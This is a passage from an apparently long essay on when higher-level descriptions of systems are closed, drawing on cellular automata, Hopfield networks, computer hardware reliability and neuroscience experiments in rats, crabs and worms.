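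In the usual Ising model, spins interact only with their neighbours, and this also breaks closure. In a ring of six spins, each of the six neighbouring pairs contributes −1 or +1 to the energy, as before. If five spins point up and one points down, two pairs disagree and the energy is −2. The energy is also −2 if three adjacent spins point up and the other three point down, because two pairs disagree there too. Flipping the lone spin in the first arrangement makes all six agree and lowers the energy to −6, but no single flip can do this in the second. Near absolute zero, the chance of reaching −6 on the next step is therefore one in six from the first arrangement and zero from the second.

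Remembering earlier energies helps an observer here too. If the energy has just risen from −6 to −2, exactly one spin must be odd. But a neighbour of that spin can then flip without changing the energy, so the group of odd spins can grow to two or three while the energy stays at −2. After a few steps the observer can no longer tell how large the group is.

The ring does have closed levels, and its symmetries give us one. Rotating the ring, reflecting it or flipping every spin leaves the rules unchanged. Grouping the arrangements that these operations turn into one another reduces the 64 arrangements to eight classes, and by Rosas's symmetry theorem the level that records the class is closed. The energy, which a physicist would naturally measure, is not closed, because it has only four values and merges classes that behave differently.

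### Parity in rows of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three values, and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a binary number.

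Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells were 1. Join the ends of the row to make a ring, and let the higher level be the parity, which is 0 if the ring contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. Each cell contributes to three cells in the next row (itself and its two neighbours), so the new total is

3 × (old total), counted modulo 2,

which has the same parity as the old total. The parity never changes, so it is closed, and it stores one bit forever. If the number of cells is not a multiple of three, no two rows lead to the same next row, so the ring as a whole stores as many bits as it has cells. The parity is one of them.

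Under rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of itself and its left-hand neighbour was 1. Each cell contributes to two cells in the next row, so the number of 1s in that row is always even. The parity is closed here as well, but only because it is 0 in every row after the first. Rosas and colleagues use the two rules to distinguish a conserved quantity that stores information from one that is merely constant.

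We can break the closure under rule 150 by cutting the ring open and treating the missing neighbours at the ends as 0. Each end cell then contributes to only two cells, so the parity changes whenever exactly one end cell is 1. Because the rule is additive, an observer could still work out the next parity from past ones, but she might need as many past parities as there are cells in the row, in which case the higher-level description would save no memory.

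### A search through all 256 rules

In these examples, someone picked the higher level by insight. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, instead searched for higher levels by computer. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a table to give each block a single value. They then checked whether the blocks themselves behaved as a cellular automaton. The test is again whether, for every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then assigning block values gives the same result as assigning the values first and running the new rule for one step.

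Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. We can group the cells into blocks of two and record only whether each block contains zero, one or two cars. These counts follow a rule of their own, regardless of which cell a single car is in. Free-flowing traffic and jams both appear at this higher level.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that the failures came from limited computing power and that larger blocks would work. Song and Grochow's *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) later checked every way of turning one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. About 3.4 × 10³⁸ tables can map seven-cell blocks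 to single cells, so the algorithm abandons a table as soon as part of it fails. It found no coarse-graining for the same 16 rules. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) reports that Dzwinel and Magiera used a different method in 2015 and narrowed the failures to rules 30 and 45 and their negations. Rule 30's output looks so random that the software Mathematica has used it to generate random numbers.

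The figure of 240 overstates how common closed levels are, because many of these coarse-grainings have almost no dynamics. Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 after one step. To coarse-grain a rule to rule 0, one only has to find a block that the rule can never produce, give that block the value 1 and give every other block the value 0. Song and Grochow found 56 coarse-grainings that earlier searches with smaller blocks had missed. Of these, 32 lead to rule 0 or its counterpart, rule 255, and 12 lead to rule 204, under which no cell ever changes.

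The search also covered only levels that treat each block separately. On a ring of cells, all 256 rules, including rule 30, have a closed level that records the pattern but not its position, because the rules treat all cells alike. A system may therefore have a closed level even if a search finds no coarse-graining in blocks.

### Predicting an unpredictable system

Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that a system can have a simple higher level even if it is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it step by step. Wolfram had proposed that many complicated rules are irreducible in this way.

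Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128 exactly. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are also black, so black regions shrink from their edges until they disappear. Changing a few cells in the starting row can alter the later pattern under rule 146 over an area that grows without limit. But if the change leaves the same blocks black, the block pattern stays the same at every later step. A system can therefore be extremely sensitive to small changes at the lower level and still have a closed higher level that those changes don't affect.

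Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary rule with such a proof is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained rule 110 to the simple rule 0, using the fact that rule 110 never produces the block 01010. They had more success with a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate any other cellular automaton. One of its coarse-grainings has four states and shows three kinds of structure that persist forever. However, the original design left part of the automaton's rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld made coarse-graining easier by having cells keep their values in those cases.

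Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* includes a simpler construction, in which each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is computationally irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict without the letters. This proves that an irreducible system can have a predictable higher-level description, though the example only combines two unrelated systems.

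Closed levels are also much more common among these rules than among arbitrary ones. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining to two values. A block of two cells has four possible states, so Israeli and Goldenfeld ran the same test on four-state automata with randomly chosen rules, and about one in 16 million passed. They attribute the difference to the way a block's table is made, by applying one short rule repeatedly, which gives it far more structure than a random table of the same size. From further experiments they conjectured that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. Some of their evidence comes from coarse-grainings that rely on blocks that can never occur, and these give only rule 0, but the trend was the same when they required the two values to cover equal numbers of block states.

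### Memories in a Hopfield network

The Hopfield network is a simple model of how a brain could store memories in the connections between its neurons. Each of its n neurons is active (+1) or silent (−1). A memory is a pattern of active and silent neurons, and a network that starts from a damaged version of a memory tends to settle into the complete one. Write x(i) for the present state of neuron i and p(k,i) for its state in stored pattern k. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

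w(i,j) = (1/n) Σₖ p(k,i) p(k,j),

so two neurons that match in most patterns excite each other and two that usually differ inhibit each other. At each step every neuron adds up its inputs. If the total is h, the neuron becomes active with probability (1 + tanh βh)/2, where a larger β means less randomness.

The higher level consists of the overlaps, one for each stored pattern:

Z(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ p(k,i) x(i).

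An overlap is 1 if the network is exactly in pattern k, −1 if every neuron is in the opposite state, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. To see whether the overlaps are closed, we put the formula for the connections into the input to neuron j and change the order of the sums:

h(j) = Σᵢ w(i,j) x(i) = Σₖ p(k,j) [(1/n) Σᵢ p(k,i) x(i)] = Σₖ p(k,j) Z(k).

The expression in square brackets is the overlap, so the neurons' present states affect the inputs only through the overlaps. If a network stores two patterns and the overlaps are 0.6 and −0.1, a neuron that is active in both patterns receives an input of 0.5, and one that is active in the first and silent in the second receives 0.7. The inputs fix the probabilities for every neuron's next state, and therefore for the next overlaps, so the overlaps are closed. Two starting states with the same overlaps have the same chance of ending in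 each memory, whichever neurons are active.

The sum over i includes neuron j itself, so the proof assumes that each neuron has a connection to itself, with strength m/n for m stored patterns. Hopfield networks usually set these self-connections to zero. The input then becomes

h(j) = Σₖ p(k,j) Z(k) − (m/n) x(j),

which depends on the neuron's own state as well as on the overlaps. Rosas defines the connections with the self-connections set to zero but derives closure from a sum that includes them, so the derivation is exact only for a network that keeps them.

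With one or two stored patterns, the overlaps stay exactly closed even without self-connections. For two patterns, the neurons divide into those on which the patterns agree and those on which they differ. The two overlaps fix how many neurons in each group match the first pattern, and nothing else affects the next overlaps. With three or more patterns, there are usually more groups than overlaps, so this argument fails.

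A network of four neurons is enough to show this failure of closure. It stores the patterns ++++, ++−− and +−+−. The states +−−+ and −++− have zero overlap with all three. With self-connections, every neuron receives zero input in both states, so its next state is equally likely to be + or −. Without them, each neuron receives −3/4 times its own state and tends to switch. With β = 1, the chance that the next state is +++−, the only state whose three overlaps are all one half, is about 10% from +−−+ and 0.5% from −++−. The current overlaps therefore don't determine the probabilities of the next ones. Earlier overlaps can't determine which of the two states the network is in either, because any state can lead to both.

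The extra term shrinks as the network grows. For 24 patterns and 400 neurons, m/n is 0.06, while the input is about 1 when the network is close to one of several unrelated patterns, so the overlaps in a large network are nearly closed. If neurons are grouped into sets that have the same values in all the patterns, the numbers of active neurons in each set still form an exactly closed level. With many unrelated patterns, however, almost every neuron is in a set of its own, so this level leaves out very little detail.

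Rosas's December 2025 simulation used 400 neurons in a 20 by 20 grid. Its 24 patterns were the letters G, J and R, each in four rotations and their four mirror images. Rosas calculated the connections with a formula that corrects for the resemblance between patterns, keeps the self-connections and requires a matching adjustment to the overlaps. The symmetries of the square give a series of coarser levels. One ignores rotation but still records whether the letter is mirrored, and the coarsest records only the evidence for each letter. Levels derived from symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later better than random groupings of the same size did.

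This comparison supports the theory only indirectly, and the evidence that these levels are closed comes from the proof. The leak depends on how much better a forecast from all 400 neurons would have been, which the comparison doesn't measure. A level's state can predict its future well even if the level leaks, and random groupings are easy to outperform.

### Where the closed levels come from

In each model, a specific feature of the rules makes a level closed. The molecules are interchangeable, the spins all affect one another equally, every cell contributes to the same number of cells, and the connections in the Hopfield network depend only on the stored patterns. The models prove that systems with many interacting parts can have a closed higher level, even when those parts are neuron-like. They also show which features to look for in other systems, since closure failed when one molecule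 was slower or when spins interacted only with their neighbours.

We can't tell from these models how common closed levels are. Researchers study them partly because they can solve them, and the estimate from cellular automata falls from one in three for elementary rules to one in 16 million for random ones. We don't know which of these a brain resembles more. Real neurons differ in shape, chemistry and connections, and no formula sets their synapses from a list of patterns, so the proofs for interchangeable parts and for the Hopfield network don't apply to them. The leak in a brain could still be small, because a molecule that moved half as readily as the other added only about 2% to the higher-level forecaster's uncertainty. The size of the leak depends on how much the differences between neurons matter to the higher level we choose, and only measurements can establish that.

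## How computers separate software from hardware, and what it costs

Engineers design computers so that software's behavior can be predicted almost entirely without the physical details of the hardware. We therefore know how they achieve this separation, what resources it takes and how it fails.

### One bit and a noisy wire

A logic gate receives voltages, which vary from chip to chip and moment to moment. Engineers turn these into reliable ones and zeros by setting limits. In one long-used family of 5-volt chips, a gate that outputs a 0 must produce at most 0.4 volts, and a gate that outputs a 1 must produce at least 2.4 volts. The receiving gate must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2.0 volts upward as a 1. The 0.4-volt difference at each end is the noise margin, the amount of interference a wire can pick up without changing the bit.

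Suppose a bit passes through a row of inverters, gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The first inverter outputs a 1 at 2.6 volts. Neighbouring wires switch at the same moment and lower the voltage to 2.3, which still counts as a 1, so the second inverter outputs a 0 at 0.2 volts. Interference raises this to 0.5, which still counts as a 0, so the third inverter outputs 2.6 volts again, unaffected by the noise on the two wires.

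A gate restores the signal in this way because it takes its output from the power supply instead of passing on the voltage it received. All inputs above 2.0 volts lead to nearly the same output, so we lose nothing by merging them into a single state called 1, and gates are designed to have this property, strong lumpability. A device that copied its input would pass the noise on. If each wire added a random error of about 0.1 volts, the typical error after 100 wires would be 1 volt, and the bit would often be unreadable.

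Errors are still possible. The table assumes random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and a gate that switches a billion times per second.

| Typical noise | Chance of exceeding the 0.4-volt margin | Average time between errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 volts | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 microseconds |
| 0.05 volts | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 19 days |
| 0.04 volts | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 million years |

A small reduction in noise therefore greatly reduces the error rate. Even so, a chip with a billion such gates would make an error every day or two at 0.04 volts, so designers need a wider margin than they would for a single gate. A wider margin generally takes more energy. The energy a gate uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so halving the voltage would save three quarters of the energy but also roughly halve the noise margin.

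### From bits to programs

Gates also need time to settle. When a simple adder computes 0111 + 0001, the carry moves from one column to the next, and the output passes through 0110, 0100 and 0000 before it reaches the right answer, 1000. This delay depends on temperature and on tiny differences between transistors. A clock hides these differences because the circuit stores the output only when the clock ticks. Designers space the ticks so that even the slowest path has time to settle, and they add extra time and voltage for chips that are hot, old or slow. These margins, called guardbands, make most chips slower than they could be.

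A bit can also flip while it sits in memory, for example when a particle from a cosmic-ray shower strikes the chip. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let the hardware work out what changed. The simplest code keeps three copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. Server memory commonly uses a more compact code, which adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and corrects any single flip. The code is in effect a coarse-graining, since the hardware treats the correct 72-bit pattern and the 72 patterns that differ from it by one bit as the same data.

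The instruction set is the layer above the circuits. It lists the operations a processor can carry out and the exact result of each, and it works as a contract between the people who make chips and the people who write programs. A programmer can rely on the ADD instruction to give the right sum, whichever circuit produces it, and manufacturers can change the circuit as long as the sums stay right. The contract usually doesn't cover how long an instruction takes. A program that reads a clock can therefore behave differently on two chips that both follow the contract, and attackers have recovered secret keys by timing other people's programs.

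### Chips that miscalculate

Some processors break the contract between hardware and software by computing wrong results without warning. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores at Google that occasionally did this and otherwise seemed fine. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were each finding a few of them per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 1,000 chips per million at Google have such faults, with rates from 318 to 1,857 per million on eleven platforms. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bits flipped by radiation.

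In Google's tests, a typical defective processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a chip picked at random would give a wrong output roughly once in 140 years, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would get one about every 12 hours. On average, then, hardware defects very rarely affect what the software computes, and nearly all the errors come from a few machines.

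Defective hardware can make correct code fail. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI models, from clusters at the technology company ByteDance. When they reran the workloads that had exposed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million runs. One fault corrupted the remainder of a division, an operation about as simple as c = a + b. The wrong result pointed outside a table, and the program crashed a few lines later, at a correct line of code.

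To predict what such a machine will do, we would have to add the chip's identity and physical condition to the higher-level description. Meta lists voltage, frequency, temperature and age among the relevant conditions. One of ByteDance's GPUs made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, and some handled 16-bit numbers correctly but not 32-bit ones. Testing before the GPUs went into use found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. Error-correcting codes don't catch these faults because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory. Repeating each calculation on other hardware can help, but, as *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes, this often adds significant overhead.

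Treating the faults as random noise, with a small chance of error in every instruction, doesn't restore closure, because real errors keep coming back on the same chips instead of spreading evenly over all of them. They also often involve more than one flipped bit. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated defects in the gates of a data-centre GPU and found that single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the cases in which bits flipped.

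### Memory rows that disturb their neighbours

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every row of cells many times per second. Reading one row over and over makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits can flip before the next rewrite. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can therefore change another program's data without writing to it, and attackers have used this to take control of computers.

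The missing variables are which memory rows are physically next to each other and how often the machine has opened each row since the last rewrite, and programmers normally see neither. One remedy is for the memory chip to count the openings itself and rewrite the neighbours of a frequently opened row early, so the programmer's description doesn't have to change.

These flips are rare in ordinary use, so a recording of normal programs would show almost no leak. But an attacker can cause them by choosing which rows to read. This illustrates the gap between prediction and control, since a level can look closed until someone intervenes on it in an unusual way.

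### The same sum in a different order

Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Large language models add up many numbers on many processors at once, and the order of addition, which can change the result, can depend on factors unrelated to the model. Zheng and colleagues found that training results changed when the network connected the GPUs in a different pattern. Moving the same training run from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the results more than a faulty GPU did. The number of requests a server handles together, called the batch size, can also change a model's output. In 2025 the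 company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the arithmetic to give the same result for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Here the missing variable is the order of the additions, or the batch size and network layout that determine it. The processors work correctly, and the instruction set is still closed. The description that fails is one level up, where the model is a mathematical formula and a sum has only one value. ByteDance restored closure by fixing the order during training. Each step took less than 0.01% longer, and engineers needed 70% less time to find faults because the order of additions could no longer cause differences between runs.

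### A circuit that nobody designed

Designers accept all these restrictions partly because they could not otherwise understand what they were building. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, removed the restrictions and let a process modelled on natural selection find a circuit by trial and error. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Each of its cells computes a simple logical function and connects to its four neighbours. The process could use a corner of 10 by 10 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits of settings. The circuit received tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz and had to output 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeated.

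The process started with 50 random settings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten bursts of tone and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best setting was kept unchanged for the next generation, and the other 49 came from recombining and slightly altering good ones. The best circuit of the first generation output 5 volts regardless of the input. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output was clean. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

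Thompson then held cells at constant values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with nearby cells.

Later measurements showed that no gate in the circuit switches while the input is high, so the logic values are the same during a long pulse as during a short one. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output settles to a value that depends on how long the pulse lasted. Some physical quantity that the logic diagram leaves out, perhaps a slowly changing charge, must therefore differ between long and short pulses. An observer who remembered the input could predict the output without knowing that quantity, but would need to know the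 temperature. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

The circuit's performance also depended on which chip it ran on, and where on that chip. When Thompson loaded the same settings into another region of the same chip, the circuit scored about 7% lower, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It also worked less well on another chip of the same model. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the same approach on a modern chip to evolve a circuit that produced pulses at a set frequency. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency.

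### Does the brain resemble the evolved circuit?

The brain also evolved, so we might expect it to lack a clean separation too. Euan McLean argues for this as part of a wider case against computational functionalism. Computers have the separation because people want to run the same programs on different machines, whereas a brain never has to download a new mind. Natural selection also doesn't plan ahead. It makes new mechanisms from whatever is already there, like a hurried programmer who adds a feature by changing lines all over the code. McLean connects this with what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls generative entrenchment, in which a feature becomes hard to change because later features depend on it. McLean also argues that separate levels waste energy, and cites neuromorphic computers, which imitate networks of neurons and can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors.

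McLean's neuromorphic example, Intel's Pohoiki Springs, doesn't support the conclusion because its chips are digital, with gates that restore their signals like any others. The machine saves energy because its layout suits a particular kind of work, and it keeps a closed logical level. Thompson's circuit is better evidence, since it needed only 32 cells and no clock, which Thompson thought was much less silicon than a human designer would need. But when signals aren't restored, noise builds up with every step. Restoration takes resources, yet it has evolved in at least one place, the long nerve fibres that renew each spike at intervals along their length. The pattern of spikes still isn't a closed level, because other things can affect when a neuron fires.

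A level can also last because so much depends on it, which is why the genetic code is nearly the same in all living things. The code uses 64 three-letter words of DNA for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many changes in DNA leave a protein's sequence the same. Enzymes also proofread each copy of the DNA. The separation is slightly imperfect, because words for the same amino acid can differ in how fast a cell reads them. Still, the code shows that evolution can build something close to a digital level and keep it for billions of years.

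McLean overlooks inheritance in his point about moving programs. Thompson proposed to make evolved circuits more reliable by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Natural selection does something like this. Genes must build a working brain in every new body, with a new mixture of other genes, and the brain must keep working through fevers, injuries and the constant replacement of its proteins. A mechanism that relied on the peculiarities of one body would not last. But this selection doesn't remove dependence on what all the bodies share. A circuit that worked on ten chips of one model might fail on another manufacturer's chip, and brains might depend on properties of cell membranes that all neurons share but transistors lack.

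Rosas and colleagues give a reason to expect closed levels in organisms. Living things survive by acting on themselves and their surroundings, and some actions take much less effort than others. Warming a glass of water is easy, but changing the momentum of one chosen molecule in it is almost impossible. If a level is closed, an organism can control it through easy, large-scale actions without managing the molecules. This is a good reason for organisms to have some closed levels, but control doesn't require closure. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by repeatedly measuring and correcting the air temperature, even though that temperature alone doesn't determine what happens next.

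McLean's arguments suggest that brains are unlikely to have a separation as sharp as a computer's, since nobody needed to understand or reprogram brains. But brains have to work in many bodies and conditions, so most microscopic differences probably have little effect on what an animal does. This suggests that some level is nearly closed, at least under the conditions brains normally meet, but not which one. Behaviour could stay the same while the spikes behind it varied a great deal, so experiments are needed to show how robust the neural circuits themselves are.

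## Experiments on living nervous systems

Neuroscientists usually describe brain activity by saying which neurons fire and when. This pattern of spikes is the obvious candidate for a higher-level description, since spikes are brief and all-or-nothing, rather like a computer's ones and zeros. It leaves out the voltages of neurons between spikes, the molecules that carry signals across synapses (the junctions between neurons), the temperature of the tissue, and the glia, which are brain cells other than neurons. All of these can affect when a neuron fires, whether as noise, as settings or as hidden signals.

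Noise consists of many small, independent events that mostly average out, such as single ion channels opening and closing. Occasionally one tips a neuron into firing, and an observer who could see the channels would have predicted that spike better. Strictly speaking, this is a leak, but as with the coin under the cup, we could replace the events with fresh random numbers and still have a process of the same kind.

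A neuron's settings, such as its temperature, change slowly compared with its spikes. A warm neuron follows a different rule from a cool one, but its temperature is constant over a few seconds. Over a day, we can add temperature to the higher-level description as a variable.

Hidden signals vary about as fast as the spikes, influence them, and cannot be worked out from earlier spikes. Only these signals break closure in a way that adding random numbers or a few extra settings cannot repair. The condition about earlier spikes matters because the higher-level forecaster may use the whole past. If a chemical's concentration can be worked out from past spikes, knowing it gives the lower-level forecaster no advantage, however strongly the chemical affects the neurons.

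### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

Suppose a single ion channel makes a neuron fire when it would otherwise have stayed silent. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, estimated what happens next in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like the input from a synapse, into 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats and counted how often a spike followed within 5 milliseconds. Across the 40 neurons, the chance of a spike rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. Earlier measurements had put the charge that arrives through one connection at about 0.31 picocoulombs, and a neuron of this type connects to about 1,500 others. One extra spike should therefore cause

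0.061 × 0.31 × 1,500 ≈ 28

further spikes, give or take 13. If each of those caused 28 more, the fifth round would contain about 17 million.

In a second experiment, the researchers made one neuron fire once and recorded its neighbours with a 16-channel probe. Over the next 10 to 20 milliseconds, the neighbours' average firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second. The calculation had predicted a rise of 0.04 to 0.08.

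The disturbance eventually stops growing because it also reaches inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, and the extra and missing spikes begin to cancel. By then the whole network is in a different state. London and colleagues calculate that such disturbances make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between otherwise identical runs. Given this variation, only a large, fast voltage change could produce a spike at a precise moment. In their recordings, changes sharp enough for 1-millisecond precision occurred about once every three hours per neuron. They conclude that this part of the cortex probably carries information in the average firing rates of large populations of neurons, at least when stimuli change slowly. They caution that large, fast voltage changes may be more common in awake animals.

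These results are strong evidence that the exact spike pattern is not closed, because one molecular event can eventually alter spikes throughout the network. A higher-level description could still be closed, as the block pattern is in cellular automaton rule 146, which is similarly sensitive. London and colleagues did not test whether population firing rates are closed.

In a related experiment, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025, *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*) used light to add a few spikes to one neuron in the visual cortex of awake mice while they monitored 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. A trained program, given only the neighbours' activity, was right about 60% of the time when identifying which of up to ten neurons the researchers had stimulated. London and colleagues had argued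 that the network's later activity cannot reveal which extra spike disturbed it. The two findings are compatible if the network keeps this information only briefly, and in the mice the program's accuracy did fall quickly once the stimulation ended.

### Warming a crab's stomach rhythm

The crab *Cancer borealis* can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single summer day. Its stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach, keeps producing rhythms after researchers remove it from the animal. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, which filters food, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Neuroscientist Eve Marder's group has used this circuit to study how a rhythm persists when the physical details beneath it change.

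In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group of neurons kept firing at the same point in the cycle. With every 10 degrees of warming, the inhibitory current into one of the neurons more than doubled and one potassium current switched off nearly four times as fast, but the voltage change that the inhibitory current produced stayed about the same.

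We therefore need to know the temperature to predict how fast the rhythm runs, but not to predict the order of firing or the share of the cycle each group takes. We also don't need it to predict whether this rhythm stays coordinated with a slower one in the same ganglion, which drives chewing at about a tenth of the speed. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, found that the two rhythms stay coordinated as the temperature rises.

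Above 23 °C, adding one number to the description is no longer enough. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace of the pyloric rhythm and heated them to 31 °C. Some preparations sped up, some slowed down and many stopped. Acidity matters too. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, found that the rhythm failed at lower temperatures when the surrounding fluid was very acidic or very alkaline.

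Crabs differ in how they fail, probably because different mixtures of currents can produce the same rhythm. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature* (2024) gives this explanation for a similar result. When researchers blocked one current with caesium, the circuit no longer responded smoothly to warming as it usually does, and the size of the disturbance varied from crab to crab. This is multiple realisability in living tissue, but the mixtures are interchangeable only over the range of conditions that crabs normally meet. Outside that range, predicting how a circuit will behave requires knowing that animal's mixture. The mixtures are still settings, since they hardly change during an experiment, but there are many more settings to know.

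Sometimes a failure that looks physical has a neural cause. Städele and Stein (2022), in *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, stopped the chewing rhythm by heating only the ganglion that generates it. When they also heated the ganglia that send signals to it, the rhythm returned, and one of the neurons that drive it became more active. A description of the heated ganglion alone was missing the activity of neurons outside it, not a physical detail beneath the spikes.

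### Signals outside the worm's wiring diagram

Researchers have mapped the synapses of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* more completely than those of almost any other animal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well this wiring diagram predicts the worm's neural activity. They modified worms so that purple light activated their neurons and a fluorescent protein showed each neuron's calcium level, which rises with activity. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and watched the rest. Across 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the pairs in the head, and 1,310 met their strict standard for a connection.

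The researchers then simulated the responses that the wiring diagram implies. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the overall match was poor, even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the data. This is partly because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that have no synapse with them. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded according to the diagram. Those responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the usual way. A search of all the pairs found 53 that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, about as long as signals through synapses.

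So the wiring diagram and the neurons' activity do not form a closed description. But the neuropeptides may not be hidden signals, because a neuron releases them when it is active. If earlier activity determines how much of a neuropeptide is present, we can add the missing connections and keep the same higher level. Randi and colleagues did something similar by building a simulation from the measured responses instead of the wiring, and it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better. However, one neuron's response to another varied between trials, sometimes even in sign, and they suspect that part of this variation comes from the worm's internal state. The description may therefore still be missing settings, or something that changes faster.

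The experiment is a limited test of spikes. Most of the worm's neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of all-or-nothing spikes, and calcium follows the voltage slowly. The worms were immobilised, and their modified strain is much less active than ordinary worms. Neuropeptides may matter less in large brains, where they would have much further to drift.

### Electric fields between neurons

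Active neurons create electric fields in the fluid around them, and these fields affect nearby neurons without a synapse. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues measured it in slices of rat cortex with 12 electrodes. The fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt. London and colleagues estimated that input from a single connected neuron changes it by about 1 millivolt. The fields could still shift the timing of spikes strongly, especially when they fluctuated fewer than eight times per second. A field pushes many neighbouring neurons in the same direction at once, so its effects don't average out as independent noise would.

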